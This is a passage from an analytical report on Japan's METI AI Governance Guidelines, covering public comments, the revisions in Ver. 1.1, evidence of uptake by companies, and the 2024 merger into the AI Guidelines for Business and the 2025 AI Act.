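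The small company tries to correct for leniency by having the self-auditors report to another auditor, who reports directly to the AI governance officer. It believes this works because the officer knows AI technology and ethics well. But that knowledge doesn't make the officer independent. If the officer also runs the management system, they have an interest in a good audit result.

Target 5-2 is to consider asking outsiders for their views on the management system. METI added non-governmental organisations and labour unions to the list of possible stakeholders in Ver. 1.1, at a commenter's suggestion. One hypothetical company sets up a committee of outside experts in AI, law, the environment and consumer affairs, and asks it about specific company problems because general comments are not enough. Another prefers informal contacts. Its staff speak at conferences, where people often give frank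 opinions privately afterwards. It also asks an outside lecturer to evaluate its work. The lecturer talks with its AI staff every day, so the advice suits the company well, but the lecturer is hardly a detached critic.

A third company decides not to ask consumers or ethics experts. It develops AI systems that its business customers use only in their own operations, and concludes that these systems have no direct connection with consumer safety, serious damage to property or discrimination. It still discusses forecast accuracy with its customers in depth.

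This example is a good test of the duty to explain a decision not to follow a target. The company appears to meet target 5-2 because it has considered the matter and has a reason, but the reason is incomplete. A system that a customer uses internally may still affect people, for example by assigning shifts to employees or ranking job applicants. If the company's systems only forecast demand for spare parts, its decision may be sound, but METI doesn't say what the systems do. METI also left the example unchanged when it added labour unions to the target, although unions are an obvious source of views on systems used in a workplace.

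The company needs to give its reason only if somebody asks, and an employee of the customer may not know which company to ask. METI also told a commenter that the Guidelines do not recommend disclosing matters that a company's reasonable internal standards would keep confidential. METI sets no test for whether a reason is good enough and names nobody to judge it. The duty may still make managers think before they decline, and it gives a persistent customer or investor a stated reason to challenge.

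### Re-analysing without fatigue

Under target 6-1, a company starts the outer cycle of agile governance by returning to targets 1-1 to 1-3. When a company seeks outside opinions under target 5-2, it should also consider asking about its AI governance as a whole.

One hypothetical company reports to top management at regular intervals even when nothing unusual has happened. A serious near miss, a surge of public attention to an incident or a change in regulation can justify an unscheduled analysis. Otherwise, the company concentrates on major trends to avoid the "governance fatigue" of reacting to every turn in the debate about AI. It may therefore miss several small warnings that don't look like a major trend, especially if inquiry staff have failed to recognise them.

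Another company puts harms and social acceptance on the agenda of its regular meetings with outside experts, who already review its management system. This avoids duplicate work, but the company then depends on the same people to judge both its procedures and the assumptions behind them.

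## Public comments, uptake by companies and the 2024 merger

METI took comments on Ver. 1.0 from 9 July to 15 September 2021 and received 12 submissions from Japan and abroad. It published its replies with Ver. 1.1, summarising the submissions in 60 numbered points without naming the commenters. Fourteen of the points led to changes, two of which only corrected the English translation.

### Why follow a document without legal force?

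The first comment on METI's list asked what a company would gain by following non-binding guidelines, or lose by ignoring them, and warned that without an answer, nobody might consult them. METI replied that the expert group had decided against binding cross-sector rules for the time being, but that companies still needed AI governance to keep risks acceptable and get the most benefit from AI. It promised to keep studying incentives. METI gave companies a good reason to govern their AI, but didn't explain why they should use these particular guidelines.

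Another commenter expected non-binding guidelines to have little effect, and noted that binding rules already governed fields such as medicine and transport. The commenter asked METI to write that the Guidelines "currently" had no legal force, so that companies would know some parts might become binding, and wanted a third party to monitor companies and certify them according to their progress. METI answered that it did not rule out regulating individual sectors, but it left the wording unchanged and did not respond to the certification proposal. A certificate would have given companies something to show customers, but the certifier would have needed its own standard for acceptable harm because the Guidelines have none.

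Some commenters called for shared national arrangements, such as a system for reviewing AI ethics across companies and free software for monitoring AI systems, arguing that it was inefficient to leave this to each firm. METI replied that goals and organisations differ too much for one arrangement to suit everyone, and cited the plant safety guidelines as an example of companies with similar problems working together. It also declined to show how agile governance would work in a particular field such as cars, because it did not want to favour one sector. In practice, these answers left the detailed work to individual industries.

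### The trade bodies

The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA) supported the Guidelines in its submission of 14 September 2021, but worried mainly about other countries' laws. The European Union was planning binding rules, and American guidance relied on existing consumer protection and credit reporting laws. Japanese companies selling in those markets would have to comply. JEITA feared they would then adopt foreign thinking at home as well, and that Japan's soft law would stop working properly. It wanted METI to persuade other governments to take the Guidelines into account. METI agreed that harmonisation was important and said it would keep pursuing it through talks between governments.

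JEITA also asked for targets for users. It thought it reasonable for users to bear some responsibility, because they may choose the data, place, time and purpose when they apply an AI system. METI replied that the Guidelines already covered operators and that the government had a handbook for consumers. That left companies that merely use AI in their work without targets or a handbook written for them.

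JEITA was concerned about bargaining power when companies share the burden of uncertainty. A subcontractor that develops an AI system may have to accept risks that its customer ought to bear, even though the customer chose the training data and decides how to use the system. METI pointed to practical examples that already mentioned the operator's responsibility. Those examples may help a developer explain its position, but they don't give it more bargaining power.

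JEITA's remaining requests included publicity, incentives, possible standardisation, and help for small firms and start-ups to understand AI better. METI's published replies cover all five of JEITA's numbered comments but not the request about small firms.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the U.S.-Japan Business Council praised the voluntary approach in *Comments on METI's "Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles"* (2021). They argued that the risks of the same AI application can vary between companies, depending on how much human oversight it has, and that companies are often best placed to judge those risks. Both groups lobby for businesses and had an obvious interest in this conclusion.

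Their criticisms were mostly about definitions. They considered it contradictory to limit the Guidelines to machine learning and then expect companies to consult them for other opaque software. METI replied that it had not meant to widen the scope, and kept the passage. They also wanted a finer classification of roles that would include researchers and the open-source community. METI instead added the words "as a business" to its definitions, which excludes people who develop or operate AI outside business. This is simpler than a new set of roles, but it doesn't help a company building on an open-source model decide who is responsible for what.

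METI answered another question about roles with the example of a translation system. A company that provides the system to clients is an operator, but one that buys it and uses it only internally is a user, so the guidelines set no targets for it.

### What changed in Ver. 1.1

Ver. 1.1 has the same 21 targets and sub-targets as METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.0* (2021). METI changed the wording of three of them, and made several smaller changes elsewhere:

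| Part of the Guidelines | Change in Ver. 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Definitions of developer, operator and data provider | Limited to those acting "as a business" |
| Target 3-2 | Japanese wording makes clear that companies may use their own training materials as well as outside ones |
| Target 3-3 | Companies share information in accordance with the principle of fair competition |
| Target 5-2 | Non-governmental organisations and labour unions join the list of stakeholders |
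| Note on AI governance goals | Mentions the benefits of AI as well as the harms |
| Explainability | New explanation of the term, based on a proposal from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Column on incidents | Companies can learn "much" about harms from past incidents, where Ver. 1.0 reported a view that there was no other way to learn |
| Example for target 5-2 | Companies "may" need to work with various stakeholders, where Ver. 1.0 said they did need to |
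| Diagram of AI proficiency | Deleted |

METI deleted a diagram meant to show that more proficient companies cope better with the risk of straying from AI principles. A commenter had pointed out that readers could take it to mean that proficient companies stray more often, and had asked what the underlying claim was based on. METI gave no evidence for the claim, which is part of the reasoning behind target 1-3.

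The addition to target 5-2 is probably the most useful change for people outside business, although a company only has to consider asking them. METI rejected a proposal to separate AI governance from corporate governance. The commenter argued that Japan's Corporate Governance Code has a different purpose, so companies should not treat AI governance as part of the "non-financial information" it covers. METI replied that AI governance might count as such information for some companies, and that each company could decide for itself.

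### Evidence of uptake

The clearest official evidence that organisations used the Guidelines was published after METI replaced them. *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026), by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and METI, lists 11 organisations whose AI governance initiatives it describes as "based on" the Guidelines: ABEJA, NEC, Toshiba, Panasonic, Fujitsu, SoftBank, NTT DATA, Ubie, IBM, Amazon Web Services and the city of Kobe.

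This is weaker evidence than it looks. The ministries wrote the description themselves, and it could mean that they arranged the case studies around the Guidelines, not that each organisation had followed them. The list is also not a random sample, as five of the ten companies had helped with the Guidelines. NEC, Fujitsu, Panasonic and SoftBank gave interviews, and NTT DATA had a member in the expert group. The outline doesn't show how many other companies used the Guidelines, or whether any tried them and gave up.

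METI thanks 21 companies and organisations for interviews, including Hitachi, Sony, the online marketplace Mercari and the insurer Sompo Japan. They told METI about their existing initiatives, and the same list appears in Ver. 1.0. The interviews therefore took place before any Guidelines were published and do not show that these companies went on to use them. JEITA's support is also limited evidence of use, because its submission does not mention any member that had applied the targets.

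An AI policy proves even less, although target 2-1 is about setting goals and a published policy is easy to find. Several large companies had published AI principles well before July 2021:

| Company | Principles listed in METI's bibliography | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | Fujitsu Group AI Commitment | 13 March 2019 |
| Sony | Sony Group AI Ethics Guidelines | Amended March 2019 |
| NEC | NEC Group AI and Human Rights Principles | April 2019 |
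| Hitachi | Principles for the Ethical Use of AI | 22 February 2021 |

Fujitsu's commitment came out 16 days before the government adopted the Social Principles, which themselves preceded the Guidelines. METI used all four documents as sources for the Guidelines, so these companies influenced METI, and a count of AI policies in 2022 would not measure the Guidelines' effect.

A company practice that resembles one of the guidelines' targets may not have come from the guidelines. Hitachi's six-monthly review resembles target 6-1, but Hitachi described it only three months after Ver. 1.0 appeared, and one of its consultants had advised on the draft. Microsoft appoints people in different countries to bring local views into its AI governance. The ministries now present this as an example, but Microsoft described it in January 2021, six months before Ver. 1.0. Better evidence would be a new procedure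 or body, such as a gap analysis committee, that a company introduced after July 2021 and itself linked to a particular target.

Consultants may have adopted the Guidelines faster than the companies METI was addressing. During the consultation, a commenter complained that an audit firm was already selling assessments of AI proficiency based on them. The commenter wanted this stopped because the text was not final and different assessors might apply different standards. METI replied only that it was working to make the Guidelines better known, without confirming or denying the claim. Even if the firm was selling assessments, the comment doesn't establish how many customers it had.

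A survey could measure uptake by asking companies whether they had used the Guidelines, which targets they had applied and what they had changed as a result. General questions about AI governance can't measure this, particularly after April 2024, when companies had a newer document to follow. This limitation applies to work such as AIガバナンス協会's *AIGAのご紹介と「AIガバナンスナビ」から見える企業実務の課題* (2024), which uses the industry association's "AI Governance Navi" to discuss problems in company practice. The association reported on a trial of the Navi in October 2024, six months after the Guidelines had been replaced.

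METI could have counted the companies using the Governance Guidelines more easily if it had asked them to report publicly. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, organisations can publish reports on how they follow an international code of conduct for advanced AI. By March 2026, 25 organisations had done so, nine of them Japanese companies, according to MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026). The code is different and covers a narrower field, so these figures don't measure use of the Governance Guidelines.

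### The 2024 merger

By 2023, Japanese companies had three sets of government AI guidelines to consult. The communications ministry had published draft guidelines on developing AI in July 2017 and guidelines on using it in August 2019, according to a timeline in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* by the METI official 飯野 (2024). In May 2023, the government's AI Strategy Council called for "guardrails" against the risks of AI.

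The two ministries merged the three documents into the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. In an outline of the January 2024 draft, METI (2024) wrote that the two older documents supplied principles for developing and using AI, while its own Guidelines supplied action targets and hypothetical examples. The main text of the new guidelines covers the aims and principles. The appendix covers how to carry them out and contains most of METI's material.

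The ministries have revised the document about once a year. They published Ver. 1.0 on 19 April 2024, Ver. 1.01 on 22 November 2024, Ver. 1.1 on 28 March 2025 and Ver. 1.2 on 31 March 2026. In summer 2026, Minoda described Ver. 1.2 as the latest version and noted that the ministries were considering a handbook and a chatbot to help companies use it.

### What became of the action targets

All 14 main targets survive under their old numbers in 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）* (2026), the Japanese appendix to Ver. 1.2. A company that built its procedures around the Guidelines can therefore still find its way around. The wording has changed more than the numbering suggests:

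| Target | The Guidelines, Ver. 1.1 | AI Guidelines for Business, Ver. 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | Understand the benefits and harms of AI systems | Also define the purpose of using AI, and relate benefits and risks to the company's own business |
| 1-3 | Be ready to explain a decision not to assess AI proficiency | Publish that decision and the reasons for it |
| 2-1 | Be ready to explain a decision not to set goals | Publish the goals, or the decision not to set any and the reasons for it |
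| 3-1-2 | Tell users about possible gaps | Tell stakeholders about possible gaps |
| 3-1-3 | Data providers describe their data sets | No longer a target; the advice is now in a column |
| 3-3 | Share information actively | Share information as far as is possible and reasonable |
| 3-4-1 | Divide the burden of dealing with uncertainty | Make clear who is responsible for dealing with uncertainty |

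The changes to targets 1-3 and 2-1 matter most, because outsiders should no longer have to ask companies for information. The ministries weaken this in the notes on putting the targets into practice, where they ask companies to publish only "if possible" and within reasonable limits. They also have not updated one example to match the new target, and its hypothetical company still only records its reasons in case a stakeholder asks.

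Target 3-1-2 now covers people who are affected by an AI system but never operate it. The ministries define stakeholders to include third parties affected directly or indirectly, which would cover an applicant refused a loan. However, target 3-3 is weaker than before, and the Japanese wording of many targets has softened from "should" to "is expected to".

In the merged guidelines, ten "common guiding principles" replace the seven Social Principles as the goals a company can adopt for judging a system if it has none of its own. Safety is now a separate principle, as are fairness, transparency and accountability, which were previously combined. The guidelines also include a new checklist based on the ten principles and a worksheet that companies can adapt.

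The ministries have added practical advice between each target and its examples. They now give system failures, data leaks and complaints as examples of incidents, a term METI had declined to define. They also list guidance for particular industries. For lenders, this includes the Financial Services Agency's principles on managing model risk and an industry association's guidelines on generative AI. In another new example, a small company with no staff to spare for AI governance writes a policy of about one page, which its managers and employees improve together by discussing real incidents. JEITA had asked for this kind of help for small firms, though there is no evidence that its request led to the example.

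### New roles

The AI Guidelines for Business address three kinds of organisation, including public bodies:

- An AI developer builds AI models and systems.
- An AI provider puts AI into products, services or business processes and supplies them to others.
- An AI business user uses AI systems or services in its work.

The merged guidelines split the old role of operator between providers and business users. According to the appendix, a business user that acquires an AI system runs it as its own asset, while a provider that supplies AI as a service runs the system behind it. This is clearer than METI's old test of whether a company was responsible "to a certain extent", although one company can still hold several roles.

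The main gain from the 2024 merger is that business users now have targets. METI said in its 2022 reply that a company buying a translation system for internal use was exempt, but such a company now counts as a business user. JEITA had asked for this in 2021. Data providers, however, no longer have targets, which is the main loss. The ministries instead hold whoever develops, provides or uses the AI responsible for the data. This is simpler, but developers still depend on what their suppliers tell them.

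"Non-business users" are consumers and others who use AI, or are affected by it, outside their work. They have no targets to meet, but business users should try to protect them from unexpected disadvantages. In the ministries' example of an AI recruitment system, job applicants are non-business users.

### The 2025 law and guideline

Japan's AI Act of 2025, which came fully into force that September, did not make the action targets compulsory. The ministries still describe the AI Guidelines for Business as non-binding in the version they published six months later. Article 13 of the Act provides for a government guideline to encourage voluntary efforts by everyone involved in researching, developing or using AI, which the AI Strategic Headquarters adopted on 19 December 2025. The Act and this general guideline sit above the AI Guidelines for Business, but companies still choose how to carry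 out the targets.

Government purchasing may give them a stronger reason to do so. In May 2025, the government adopted a guideline on buying and using generative AI, which it wrote with the AI Guidelines for Business in mind. The ministries' description of it mentions risks to consider when buying, but not the extra points the expert group suggested in 2021.
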